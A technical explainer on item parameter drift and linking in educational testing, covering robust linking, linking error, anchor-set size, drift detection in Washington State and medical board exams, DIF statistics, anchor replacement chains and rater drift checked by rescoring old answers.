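Three of the five items shifted by exactly −0.3, a fourth by −0.2, and the fifth in the opposite direction. Robust linking gives more weight to the four items that roughly agree, and how much more depends on how it penalises an item's distance from the common shift. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, and squaring gives a distant item a large influence on the result. If the analyst minimises the sum of absolute distances instead, the common shift is the median, −0.3, and the students' gain becomes 0.30 logits. A more extreme penalty, the L0 loss, counts only how many items miss the common shift, regardless of distance, and also gives a gain of 0.30 logits.

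The choice between averaging, mean-sigma and curve matching changes the gain by about 0.02 logits, while the decision whether to trust the fifth item changes it by 0.10. Robust linking assumes that most items kept the same difficulty across rounds and that the few that shifted are faulty. An analyst who wants to drop the fifth item needs to explain why its difficulty changed.

The OECD found that between 2018 and 2022, PISA reading success rates fell most on tasks that ask students to evaluate and reflect, and least on tasks that ask them to find a single piece of information. Over the longer period to 2025, the declines were more even across types of task, but long texts still contributed strongly. If a link consisted mostly of short texts with a few long ones, the long ones would have the largest shifts, a robust method would give them little weight, and the reported decline would shrink.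 If stamina with long texts is part of reading as PISA defines it, the method would have removed some of the change it was supposed to measure.

None of these methods would detect a drop in effort that affected all the link items equally. The evidence on effort is mixed. In most countries, students reported less effort on the 2025 test than students had reported in 2018 or 2022, and hasty wrong answers became more common. But the OECD found slightly fewer students in 2025 giving the same response to every statement in a questionnaire scale that contains contradictory statements. The decline in reading was also often steeper among students who took reading first, so tiredness is a poor explanation. The OECD concludes that the decline is unlikely to be an artefact of measurement. The link items are used to measure the size of the decline, and these additional checks provide the reasons for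 ruling out other causes.

*Estimating Longitudinal Trends with Differential Item Functioning* compares five ways of handling drift in simulated data, where the true trend is known. All use the two-parameter model with two time points. The first two, joint calibration and fixed parameters, do not allow for drift. The third, robust linking, has two forms, Haebara's curve matching and a method by Haberman that works directly on the item parameters, both with penalties that reduce the influence of outlying items. The fourth tests each item for drift and estimates the trend again from the items that pass. The fifth, regularised estimation, gives every item its own drift but penalises drift, so that most drifts shrink towards zero and only well-supported ones remain.

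The simulation varied the number of students and items, the size of the drift and the proportion of items affected. It also varied whether the drift was balanced, with some items becoming easier and others harder, or unbalanced, with most of it in one direction. Unbalanced drift is more harmful because it does not average out and so biases the estimated trend. Regularised estimation generally performed best, with little bias in the mean or the spread at the second time point. Among the robust methods, Haberman linking with the L0 loss performed best when drift was unbalanced.

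Tests for drift often miss items that have drifted. One test uses the root mean square deviation, which measures how far an item's observed response curve lies from the curve that the shared parameters predict. Commonly used limits were too lenient, and satisfactory results required limits as strict as 0.03 to 0.05, especially when drift was unbalanced.

These results favour methods that look for a few drifting items among many stable ones. A penalty that pushes most drift estimates to zero works well if most items don't drift. Evidence from PISA's reading tasks suggests that nearly all items drift, and that those with long texts drift more, so the methods may not rank the same way there.

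### Why more students do not reduce the linking error

The gain of 0.20 logits in the example comes from five questions, and another five might have shown a gain of 0.30 or 0.10. Linking error measures this uncertainty. The simplest estimate treats the link items as a random sample of all the questions that could have been used, and divides the standard deviation of their shifts by the square root of their number. The shifts differ from their mean by −0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.3. Their squares add up to 0.12, so the standard deviation is √(0.12/4) = 0.17 and the linking error is 0.17/√5, or about 0.08.

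The example does not quite establish that the students improved. A gain 2.6 times its error would usually count as statistically significant, but five items give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With the t distribution, which allows for this, the 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to just over 0.4.

Testing more students hardly helps. The shift on an item is the sum of the students' gain (with its sign reversed), the item's own drift, and noise from testing a limited number of people. More students reduce the noise but not the drift. With 1,000 students in each round and abilities that have a standard deviation of one logit, the change in average ability has a sampling error of about 0.045. Combining this with the linking error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a total of 0.09. With 100,000 students in each round, the sampling error almost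 disappears, but the total is still 0.08. Twenty link items with the same spread of shifts would cut the linking error to 0.04.

That last figure holds only if the items drift independently. Reading questions often come in groups about one passage, and the whole group may shift together if the passage goes out of date. Twenty questions on five passages could then link the rounds little better than five independent questions would.

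The average science score over 35 countries fell by 3 points in 2025, but the OECD does not count the fall as significant. Suppose each country's average had a sampling error of 3 points in each round, which is generous for samples of several thousand students. The change over 35 countries would then have a sampling error of only about 0.7 points, roughly a quarter of the fall. The OECD must therefore be including some other uncertainty that does not shrink as countries are added, probably from the link. All the countries share the link items, so an error in the link moves all their trends in the same direction.

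Link error shifts every country's trend by the same amount, so it cancels out when trends are compared between countries. Reading scores rose by 16 points in Türkiye and fell by 45 in Latvia between 2022 and 2025. If the link made every country's trend 2 points too low, the corrected changes would be +18 and −43, and the difference between them would still be 61 points. The error does not cancel out when an item drifts in only one country, for instance because its subject entered the national curriculum.

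Linking errors also build up over several rounds. If one set of items links round 1 to round 2 and another links round 2 to round 3, the gains add up and so do the squared errors. Two independent links with an error of 0.08 each produce an error of 0.11 over the whole period. Keeping the same items throughout would avoid this, but they would have more time to leak or go out of date.

### How many anchors are enough

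Older advice on how many items two tests should share gives round numbers. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) recounts Coffman's 1971 rule of 20 items or 20 percent of the test, whichever is larger. Hills and colleagues (1988) tried anchor sets of several sizes with 45 unshared questions and found that 10 or more anchors worked well, while 5 did not. Yang and Houang (1996) found little difference between 12, 20 and 30 anchors in a test of 60 items. These numbers are awkward for a short test, because if a test of 30 difficult puzzles has to share 20 with its replacement, anyone who has seen the original already knows most of the replacement.

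The paper's own simulation varied the length of the test from 20 to 80 items and the proportion of anchors from 5 to 25 percent, giving between 1 and 20 anchors, and compared the estimated abilities, difficulties and discriminations with the true ones. The estimates of ability and discrimination improved logarithmically with the number of anchors, with no threshold at which a link suddenly became good enough. Each doubling of the anchors brought roughly the same benefit, so the first few additions helped most. A longer test could partly make up for a smaller proportion of anchors, and vice versa.

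High-quality anchors, those with high discrimination and little room for guessing, strongly improved the results. The choice among mean-sigma, related methods and the two curve-matching methods had only minor effects. Samples of fewer than 100 people were inadequate. Samples of 100 or 500 were defensible under some conditions, although with 100 the estimation occasionally risked failing to reach a solution.

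The simulation did not vary drift, so its results apply to how many anchors an analyst needs when the anchors are sound and the data are noisy. When the anchors move, the number needed depends on how much linking error is acceptable. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.17 logits, as in the five-item example, a linking error of 0.05 takes 12 anchors, 0.03 takes 34, and 0.02 takes 75. A project should decide how small a change it wants to detect before it settles on a number, and the rules of 10 or 20 items look too low for changes of much less than a tenth of a logit.

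In preference data, a value-neutral pair has only two options, so a rater who guesses is right half the time. The highest guessing rate in the simulation was 25 percent. Preference data may need more value-neutral pairs, or pairs that are easier for an attentive rater to tell apart, than the simulation results suggest.

In the candour study, the developer has to divide a limited budget between anchor pairs and judgments per pair. Suppose each round has 5,000 judgments, all from different raters, choices split about evenly, and pairs drift as much as the five items did. Five pairs with 1,000 judgments each would measure the shift between rounds with an error of about 0.09 logits. Fifty pairs with 100 judgments each would reduce the error to about 0.05 for the same money. But the estimate for each pair would be much noisier, so the developer would find it harder to see which pairs had drifted.

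## State and licensing exams: finding and replacing anchor items that have changed

From 1997 to 2009, Washington State tested its tenth-graders in mathematics with an exam that changed every year. To keep the performance standard the same, each exam repeated about a dozen questions from the previous year's exam to link the two. *Stability of Item Parameters in Equating Items* (Liaw, 2012) examined the 60 questions that linked the exams of 1999 to 2004, each used in two successive years, using the answers of 6,000 students from each year.

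The state put the years on a common scale with the mean shift described for PISA and then checked each link question. It stopped using a question as an anchor if the question's new difficulty, converted to the old scale, differed from its old difficulty by more than 0.30 logits. In Liaw's figures, one of the 60 questions exceeds this limit. That question, about an algebraic expression for the number of dollars left, became 0.39 logits easier between 2002 and 2003.

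### Robust z and the area between curves

A fixed limit ignores how much the other link questions moved. Liaw therefore also used robust z, which compares an item's shift with the shifts of the whole set:

robust z = (shift − median shift) / (0.74 × interquartile range)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the shifts. Multiplying it by 0.74 gives roughly the shifts' standard deviation if they are normally distributed. Analysts usually flag an item as drifting when its robust z is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

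The five link items in the PISA example shifted by −0.3, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.1. Their median is −0.3 and their interquartile range is 0.1, so the last item has a robust z of 0.4/(0.74 × 0.1), or about 5.4. The next highest z is 1.4. Dropping the last item raises the students' estimated gain from 0.20 to 0.275 logits.

The same item would pass with a value of 1.7 on an ordinary z, which uses the mean and standard deviation, because an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. No item in a set of five can reach 1.96 on the ordinary z, however far it moves, because the highest possible value is 4/√5, or 1.79. The item would also narrowly pass Washington's rule, since its shift is exactly 0.30 logits from the average of all five items, though it is 0.375 from the average of the other four.

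In Washington, robust z flagged nine of the 60 questions and the ordinary z flagged five. Robust z depends on how much the other items' shifts vary, so the same shift can be flagged in one year and not in another. It flagged a question that moved 0.14 logits in 2002–03, when the middle half of the shifts spanned only 0.06 logits, but not one that moved 0.23 logits in 2000–01, when the middle half spanned 0.15 logits. When most anchors barely move, robust z will flag items whose drift is too small to matter.

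Liaw's other method measured the area between a question's response curves in the two years. A curve can change its slope as well as its position, so this method can detect drift that a comparison of difficulties misses. One question, about the sum of two spinners, became only 0.06 logits harder, but its discrimination rose from 0.47 to 0.70, and the area between its curves was the largest of any question. The area method flagged 12 questions, including five that robust z had not flagged.

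### Why questions age

Some of the questions that drifted had been printed differently from one exam to the next. In 2000, a question about the coordinates of a reflected point explained "reflected" as "flipped". The 2001 exam left out the explanation and printed the question two places earlier, and the question became 0.26 logits harder. A question about a line graph became 0.25 logits easier after the state labelled the graph's axes.

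Other changes had less predictable effects. A question about dice became 0.23 logits easier after the state put "at least" in bold, but a question about boxes became 0.24 logits harder after it put "least to greatest" in bold. A third question stayed stable after "percentage" was put in bold. Neither method flagged a question about splitting a pizza bill after the names in it changed from Carol and Dan to Farhana and Jamal.

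Liaw also looked for types of question that drift more than others, and lists 16 unstable questions, some of which passed the usual limits only narrowly. Questions with a story or practical setting appeared less stable than abstract ones, as did questions that had moved two places in the exam, but the numbers are too small to support either pattern. The list includes 13 of the 43 questions with a story or setting and three of the 17 abstract ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It includes only two of the six questions that moved two places.

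An earlier experiment that Liaw cites provides stronger evidence that position matters. Whitely and Dawis (1976) put the same 15 questions in test forms that differed only in where those questions appeared, and six of them differed significantly in difficulty across forms.

Testing programmes fear exposure more than any other cause of drift, but even a fairly wide leak may change an item's difficulty only a little. Suppose half of all candidates would normally answer a question correctly, and one in ten has now seen the answer. The success rate rises from 50 to 55 percent, a drift of 0.2 logits, which is too small to be flagged under Washington's rule. The drift would exceed 0.3 logits only if the leak reached 15 percent of candidates.

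Teaching can change a question's difficulty too. Liaw cites Yen, Green and Burket (1987), who compared one local school authority with the United States as a whole on a fifth-grade mathematics test. Measurement questions were relatively harder for the local authority's students and number questions relatively easier, presumably because of what their schools emphasised. In Washington, Liaw found too little evidence to attribute the changes in difficulty to either exposure or teaching.

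Finally, changes in the world can alter a question's difficulty, as happened with NAEP's question on acid rain. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a medical exam with a question about HIV in 1986 and again in 1992. In 1986 the question would have tested obscure knowledge of immunology, but by 1992 a candidate could have learned the answer from the news.

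These causes need not affect everyone, since a leak reaches only some candidates and a new curriculum reaches some schools before others. Park, Lee and Xing (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, studied 21 questions that TIMSS, an international mathematics and science study, had repeated in 1999, 2003 and 2007. TIMSS treats such questions as unchanged. They found evidence that the students belonged to two hidden groups. If so, a single difficulty for each question is at best an average across the two groups.

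### Where the limits come from

O'Neill and colleagues worked for two American medical boards, one that certifies family doctors and one that certifies paediatricians. Both boards use a limit of 0.6 logits, twice Washington's. The family medicine board typically finds that 10 to 25 percent of its anchors exceed this limit. At the paediatrics board, the share is usually 5 to 15 percent in the largest exams and 10 to 30 percent in the subspecialty exams, which have far fewer candidates.

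Some of the extra flags in the small exams are probably noise. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* (Stahl and Muckle, 2007) reports simulations in which a question's estimated difficulty had an average standard error of 0.17 logits with 200 candidates and 0.07 with 1,000. A fixed limit will therefore flag more questions whose difficulty hasn't changed in a small exam than in a large one.

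A significance test adjusts for sample size by dividing the change in difficulty by its standard error, but with enough candidates even a trivial change becomes significant. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* simulated an item pool without any drift and found that the share of false alarms rose with the number of people tested.

Limits such as 0.3 and 0.5 logits go back to the 1970s, when Benjamin Wright and his colleagues at the University of Chicago worked out how much random error in question difficulties a test could tolerate. Random errors make some questions look too hard and others too easy, so they largely cancel out over a long test, but drift from a leak moves every affected question in the same direction. A programme that uses Wright's limits for drift therefore assumes that its drift largely cancels out too.

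### Comparing people with equal scores

Other methods, from research on differential item functioning (DIF), don't require estimates of difficulty. They take people from the two rounds who have the same score and compare how they answer a single question. The rest of the exam differs from year to year, so the score used for matching has to come from the other anchor items.

Suppose an analyst divides people into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, each with 100 people from each round, and looks at their answers to one anchor item.

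| Score on the other anchors | Round 1, right/wrong | Round 2, right/wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40/60 | 55/45 | 0.55 |
| High | 70/30 | 80/20 | 0.58 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer in round 1 divided by the odds in round 2. If the question had stayed the same, it would be about 1 in each row. A larger share of strong students in round 2 would raise the overall success rate, but it would leave these ratios alone because each row compares people with similar scores. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the rows into one ratio, where N is the number of people in a row:

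ratio = Σ(right₁ × wrong₂ / N) / Σ(wrong₁ × right₂ / N)

Both rows have 200 people, so N cancels out and the ratio is (40 × 45 + 70 × 20) / (60 × 55 + 30 × 80), or 3,200/5,700, which is 0.56. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to put it on its delta scale, which gives 1.36. The positive sign means the question became easier in round 2. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large if they are also statistically significant. These boundaries correspond to about 0.43 and 0.64 logits, so Washington's limit of 0.30 is stricter than ETS's lower boundary, and the medical boards' limit is close to the upper one.

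The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss drift that goes in different directions for weak and strong candidates. Logistic regression allows for this:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × round + b₃ × (score × round)

The variable *round* is 0 for the first round and 1 for the second. If only b₂ differs from zero, there is uniform drift, meaning the question has become easier or harder by the same amount for everyone. If the interaction term b₃ differs from zero, the size of the change depends on the score, as it would for the spinner question with its steeper curve. For preference labels, the outcome would be a candid choice, and the score would be the rater's number of candid choices on the other anchor pairs.

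The matching score serves as the anchor, so drifting items in the score can make comparisons misleading (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). Leaving the item under study out of the score does not remove drift in the other items. A common remedy, purification, removes flagged items from the score and repeats the test until the list of flagged items stops changing. It works only if the remaining items are stable.

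### Stable items that appear to drift

Some software creates apparent drift by forcing its estimates to sum to zero. Stahl and Muckle describe this problem in Winsteps, a widely used program for the Rasch model. When an analyst fixes the anchors at their old difficulties, Winsteps reports each anchor's displacement, the difference between the fixed value and a fresh estimate from the new data. Because the fresh estimates must average zero, the displacements must also sum to zero.

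If 50 of 100 questions leak and become 0.4 logits easier, the average difficulty falls by 0.2 logits. After the program restores the average to zero, the leaked questions appear only 0.2 logits easier than before, and the 50 unchanged questions appear 0.2 logits harder. An analyst might conclude that the drift was harmless because it looked small and balanced.

Stahl and Muckle simulated 81 combinations of exam length, number of candidates, and amount and direction of drift. Whenever all the drift made questions easier, the stable questions appeared to become harder. This effect grew with exam length and the proportion of drifting questions, but the number of candidates made no difference. It exceeded two standard errors only when half the questions had drifted, which Stahl and Muckle compare to a serious security breach. When equal numbers of questions became easier and harder, the effect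 disappeared.

They recommend plotting the displacements, because stable questions all have nearly the same displacement and form a flat band. This helps if the leaked questions move by varying amounts. If all 50 moved by the same amount, the plot would show two flat bands, with no way to tell which one contains the stable questions.

### Drift that all the anchors share

Every method in this section detects only drift relative to the other anchors, and better software can't fix this. Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five items in the Rasch model. Three are equally difficult for two groups, while the fourth is 0.6 logits easier for the second group and the fifth is 0.8 logits easier. An analyst who wrongly assumes the fifth item hasn't changed and uses it as the only anchor will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 logits. The first three items will then seem 0.8 logits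 harder for that group, and the fourth 0.2 logits harder. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so more data can't show which is right.

The data do determine how items have moved relative to one another. In both descriptions, the fifth item has become 0.2 logits easier than the fourth and 0.8 logits easier than the first. The analyst needs a further assumption to say which of them moved. Wallin and Huang show that taking the median shift as the common shift, as in robust linking, gives the right answer here because three of the five items are stable. If three items had leaked and become easier by the same amount, the rule would have treated them as stable and the two sound items as faulty.

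In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance (2024)*, two groups took a real 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions, and the results depended heavily on the choice of anchor. With the first question as the anchor, almost every other question seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Choosing another anchor shifts all the estimated differences by the same amount. The paper also selects an anchor automatically, choosing the one that concentrates the differences in as few questions as possible, which is question 12. This procedure again assumes that most questions do not differ in difficulty between the groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items (2021)* finds the same implicit assumption in regularised methods that select anchors automatically.

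In the extreme case, every anchor shifts by the same amount, and neither robust z nor the Mantel-Haenszel ratio reveals it. If all of Washington's link questions had become 0.2 logits easier because teachers had practised them in class, the state would have added 0.2 logits to its estimates of students' ability. Robust z subtracts the median shift, so it would have been zero for every question. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio would have been about 1, because practice would have inflated second-year students' matching scores as well as their success on each question. Evidence of such a shift has to come from outside the anchor set. For example, if students had practised only the old questions, the new ones would seem harder than the state expected from earlier trials.

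### Whether to drop a flagged item

Testing programmes usually remove flagged items from the link, although an item can stay in the exam and count towards scores with a newly estimated difficulty. One reason to remove them is that a leaked item misrepresents what students have learned. But an item may also have become easier because students learned more, which is an argument for keeping it in the link.

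Simulations mostly support removing anchor items that have changed, but with conditions. *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn* (Sukin, 2010) combined a simulation with real data from a state's science tests, where Sukin suspected that teaching had changed between years. Removing flagged items put more students into the correct proficiency category and usually did not misrepresent their growth. Her recommendation applies to programmes with large anchor sets spread over many booklets. *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve* (Yanmei Li, 2012) studied exams with a few questions worth several points each. Removing a changed question of this kind could leave an anchor set that no longer resembled the exam, but it still generally improved linking.

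In other simulations, removal mattered less or drift did little damage. Chen's *Remove or Keep* (2013) let three or eight link items drift and compared three linking methods. Removing the drifting items improved joint calibration. With fixed item parameters or the Stocking-Lord method, the type and size of the drift had little effect. *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift* (Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil, 2026) made one or two of eight anchors harder by 0.25 or 0.5 units on a scale where ability had a standard deviation of 1. Drift alone caused no meaningful bias, although it made the link more variable. When weaker students also skipped more questions, errors grew by more than the sum of the separate effects of drift and missing data. The study did not test removal.

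Whether a bias matters depends on how people use the scores. If two of eight anchors moved by 0.5, a simple average of the shifts would change by 0.125. That is small compared with the uncertainty in one candidate's score, but larger than many of the changes in national averages that trend studies try to detect.

The simulations also can't settle the main disagreement, because their programmers decide in advance that drift is an error and then measure how well each method recovers the true ability. In a real exam, somebody has to decide whether the change is part of what the exam measures, as with PISA's long texts. If it is, removing the item creates another linking error, according to Miller and Fitzpatrick (2009), whom Chen cites.

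Removing an anchor item can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the five-item example, dropping the fifth item cuts the linking error from 0.08 to 0.025 logits, and the 95 percent interval for the gain, which had just included zero, now runs from about 0.20 to 0.35. The smaller error does not account for the possibility that the fifth item, though different from the other four, should have been kept, so an honest report would give both results and the reason for preferring one.

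In Washington, removing all the items that robust z flagged would have changed the five links very little, by at most 0.024 logits each, because in most years some flagged items had become harder and others easier. In 2002–03, removing all four flagged items would have moved the link by 0.016 logits. Removing only the one that broke the state's 0.30 rule would have moved it by 0.035, because that would have left two flagged items that had become harder and only one that had become easier.

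According to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, some licensing programmes check a question's difficulty after several hundred candidates have answered it. If the difficulty changes moderately in the same direction in two successive item pools, they replace the old value with the average of the two new ones. If it changes a lot, they withdraw the question before the next exam period. Averaging keeps a useful question in use, but it treats the change as a property of the question, so the trend leaves out any part of the change that came from real learning.

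### Replacing anchors a few at a time

Even sound anchors have to retire eventually. Suppose a programme has 20 anchors in four blocks of five, and replaces one block each round.

| Round | Anchor blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, E |
| 3 | C, D, E, F |
| 4 | D, E, F, G |

Blocks B, C and D link round 2 to round 1, which places the new items in block E on the original scale. Block E can then help link round 3 to round 2. Fifteen items connect each pair of neighbouring rounds, and no item is used for more than four rounds. A cautious programme would follow the advice that came out of NAEP's reading anomaly and use a new block in two rounds before counting it towards the trend, so that it can first find and drop any items that change right away.

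The result is a chain, in which linking errors build up as they do in PISA. Ten rounds need nine links. If each link has an independent error of 0.05 logits, the total error is √(9 × 0.05²), or 0.15 logits. A change of 0.2 logits would then be clear between neighbouring rounds but not between the first and the tenth. Judging by the spread of the shifts in Liaw's data, Washington's links had errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 logits each, which combine to about 0.075 logits between 1999 and 2004.

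Errors in the same direction accumulate much faster than random ones. Each of Washington's links compared the questions' first year with their second. If every question became 0.05 logits easier on its second use, because some students had practised on the earlier exam, each link would overstate the students' progress by 0.05 logits. After nine links the false gain would be 0.45 logits, three times the total from random errors of the same size. None of the tests for drift would detect it, because all the anchors in each link would have moved together. Chen cites simulations by Wollack, Sung and Kang in which drift compounded over several occasions.

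Block D appears in both the first and last of the four rounds, so the analyst can partially check the chain by linking those two rounds directly. But block D has only five items, which could have drifted over three intervals. If each item drifts independently by a standard deviation of 0.17 logits per interval, the direct link has an error of 0.13 logits, compared with 0.08 for the chain. A large disagreement between the two would suggest a problem, but a small one would be hard to interpret.

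*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Duolingo, replaces the chain with direct links to one reference period. Software generates many of the questions on the company's English test, so its item bank changes constantly. The researchers divided about a year of data into four quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They fitted a model to each quarter separately, then linked the first, second and fourth quarters to the third. Comparing any two quarters requires at most two links, and adding another quarter does not require refitting the old data.

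Before each link, the method screens the anchors by fitting a provisional mean-sigma link, removing the tenth of the anchors furthest from it, and repeating this up to five times. It removes the worst tenth even if those items have drifted little, and five repetitions could remove about 40 percent of the anchors. Duolingo's bank is large enough to lose that many, but Washington would have lost up to five of its dozen link questions each year. The final link uses a robust form of Haebara's curve matching, which gives more weight to anchors with more responses and reduces the influence of outliers.

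The method also accounts for linking error. The model produces many plausible sets of item parameters rather than a single best estimate for each item. The researchers solved the link separately for 200 of these sets in each quarter. The 200 links differ slightly, so the spread of the linked difficulties includes uncertainty about the link. The researchers then combined the quarters, giving more weight to precise estimates and counting the model's prior assumptions about each item only once.

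For comparison, they fitted a single model to the whole year's data. The two approaches' item difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the average ability in each quarter agreed to within 0.08 units. The new method's uncertainties were slightly too small, averaging 91 to 98 percent of the single model's. The quarterly method therefore reproduces the single model's results with less work. The comparison is weaker evidence about drift, because the single model assumes that the items stayed the same all year.

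Direct links also can't be used indefinitely, because fewer items from the reference quarter remain in use as the bank changes, and those that remain have had the longest time to leak. Eventually the programme has to choose a new reference quarter and link it to the old one. This creates a chain again, but with far fewer links than a chain through every quarter.

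## Rescoring old answers: a fixed sample as a check on raters

The methods for finding drifting items assume that the same answer would get the same score each year. Multiple-choice questions meet this condition, but written answers need raters to judge them, and the raters change. Suppose a reading test repeats a question that asks pupils to explain a character's motive, and raters give each answer a 1 if it is adequate and a 0 if not. In the first year 80 percent of answers get a 1, and in the second year 74 percent do. The second year's pupils may be worse at explaining motives, or its raters may be stricter.

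Repeating the question can't show whether lower scores come from weaker pupils or stricter raters, because the pupils and the raters are both new.

Testing programmes separate the two by having the second year's raters rescore a sample of the first year's answers, as the essay-scoring board did with old essays. This is called trend scoring. A systematic difference between the old and new scores must come from the raters or from the rules and conditions under which they work. The gap between the two occasions can be long. For NAEP's long-term reading assessment, raters in 2020 rescored answers that 9-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. (NCES, the National Center for Education Statistics, is the federal agency that publishes NAEP's technical documentation.)

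Hill (2007), in *Comparability of Assessment Results across Years*, warns that some states and contractors had assumed that the same training would produce the same scoring. He argues that only rescoring old answers can confirm this, and that they must be mixed with new ones so that raters can't tell them apart. Raters who recognise a check may score it more carefully than their ordinary work. Disguising old answers was usually impossible on paper, but it became practical once raters read scanned answers on a screen.

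### Agreement and drift

The simplest way to compare old and new scores is to count how often they match. This measures how noisy the scoring is, not whether it has drifted. Here are the results for two imaginary teams that each rescored 200 old answers on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Old score | Noisy team: 0 | 1 | 2 | Lenient team: 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50 answers) | 30 | 18 | 2 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
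| 1 (100 answers) | 18 | 64 | 18 | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| 2 (50 answers) | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| New total | 50 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 65 |

The noisy team matched the old score on only 62 percent of answers, but it gave as many 0s, 1s and 2s as the old raters, so the average was unchanged. Its scores are still a poor guide to any one pupil. The lenient team matched the old score on 90 percent of answers and scored the other 20 higher. This raised the average from 1.0 to 1.1, a rise of 0.14 standard deviations, which is about as large as some of the effects of NAEP's changed booklets in 1986. A programme that looked only at agreement would prefer the lenient team.

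For NAEP, NCES expects agreement on rescored answers to fall within 8 percent of the agreement between raters in the previous assessment for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent for those worth four to six. Agreement should approach 100 percent on a simple mathematics question, while 60 percent is acceptable on a complex six-point writing task. NCES also uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and wants it above 0.7 for the shorter scales. The lenient team, with a kappa of 0.84, would pass both checks if the old raters had agreed with one another 95 percent of the time.

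To find drift, an analyst must compare the bottom-row totals with the old ones. NAEP has used a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between new and old scores by its standard error. The lenient team's t is 4.7 and the noisy team's is 0. But the test only measures a change in the average. If raters had moved ten of the 1s down to 0 and ten up to 2, the average would stay at 1.0 even though they had changed how they used the scale. Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, found that the t-test had little power to detect such balanced shifts. Stuart's Q, which compares the whole distribution of scores, detected them well.

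### How choosing answers by their old score imitates drift

Both imaginary teams received a sample with the same mix of scores as the full set of old answers, which is called a proportional design. If only 2 percent of answers earned the top score, a proportional sample of 200 would contain four of them, too few to show whether raters still recognise a top answer. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, note that this shortage becomes a problem when pupils improve and top answers become more common. A programme may therefore use a balanced design, with equal numbers of answers from each score level, or a mixed design, which selects half the sample by each method.

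Balanced samples can make unchanged raters look as if they have drifted. McClellan and colleagues give an example in which 80 percent of answers have a score of 1, and a second rater from the same year would confirm 90 percent of the 1s but change 40 percent of the 0s to 1s. Out of 1,000 answers, 80 would move from 1 to 0 and 80 from 0 to 1, so the number of 1s would stay the same. If the programme instead selects 100 answers from each score level, 10 of the old 1s become 0s and 40 of the old 0s become 1s. The share of 1s in the sample rises from 50 to 65 percent, although the raters are as strict as before.

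This is regression to the mean. Some answers have a low score because they are weak, and others because they are borderline and got a strict or inattentive rater. When someone rescores them, the unlucky ones tend to score higher. Answers that got a high score by luck tend to score lower. In a proportional sample the rises and drops cancel out, but a balanced sample contains too many answers from the smaller group, here the 0s.

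The size and direction of the false drift depend on the sample. McClellan and colleagues show that if the same unchanged raters rescored a sample with 90 percent old 1s, 85 percent of the new scores would be 1s. With 70 percent old 1s, 75 percent would be. Kappa does not protect against this because it also varies with the sample. It would be 0.50 in a proportional sample, 0.41 in the 90 percent sample and 0.525 in the 70 percent sample.

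A badly chosen sample can also hide real drift. Suppose a stricter team changes 20 percent of the old 1s to 0 and 20 percent of the old 0s to 1. In a sample with 100 of each, the team lowers 20 scores and raises 20, so the average stays the same.

| | Unchanged raters | Stricter raters |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1s that get a 1 again | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Old 0s that now get a 1 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
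| Share of 1s in the sample (was 50%) | 65% | 50% |
| Paired t | 4.4 | 0 |
| Exact agreement (84% within the first year) | 75% | 80% |
| Share of 1s if they rescored every old answer (was 80%) | 80% | 68% |

The paired t-test and the agreement rule both flag the unchanged raters and pass the stricter team, which would have lowered the share of 1s by 12 percentage points.

### Comparing answers with the same old score

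*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. The programme sets how many old 0s and 1s go into the sample, but not the new scores raters give them. The analysis should therefore treat each old score separately and compare the new raters with first-year raters in the same position.

This requires a second set of scores from the first year. Many programmes already have one, because they routinely send some answers to two raters as a check. NAEP does this for 5 percent of answers in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones. In the example, among answers with a first score of 0, second raters in the first year scored 40 percent as 1. Unchanged raters in the second year also score 40 percent as 1, so there is no difference to explain. The stricter team scores 20 percent as 1, and this drop is visible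 whatever mix of answers the programme selected.

The analyst then combines the results for the separate score levels into one test. Donoghue and Sgammato's preferred version weights each level by how common it was in the first year:

E = Σ w × (new mean − first-year mean) / √(Σ w² × s²)

Here w is the weight of a score level and s is the standard error of the difference at that level. For the stricter team, the weighted difference is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.20) = −0.12, the 12-point drop in the last row of the table. With 100 double-scored first-year answers at each level, the standard error is 0.042, so the drop is nearly three times its standard error. A drop half as large would be about 1.5 times its standard error and would usually be attributed to chance.

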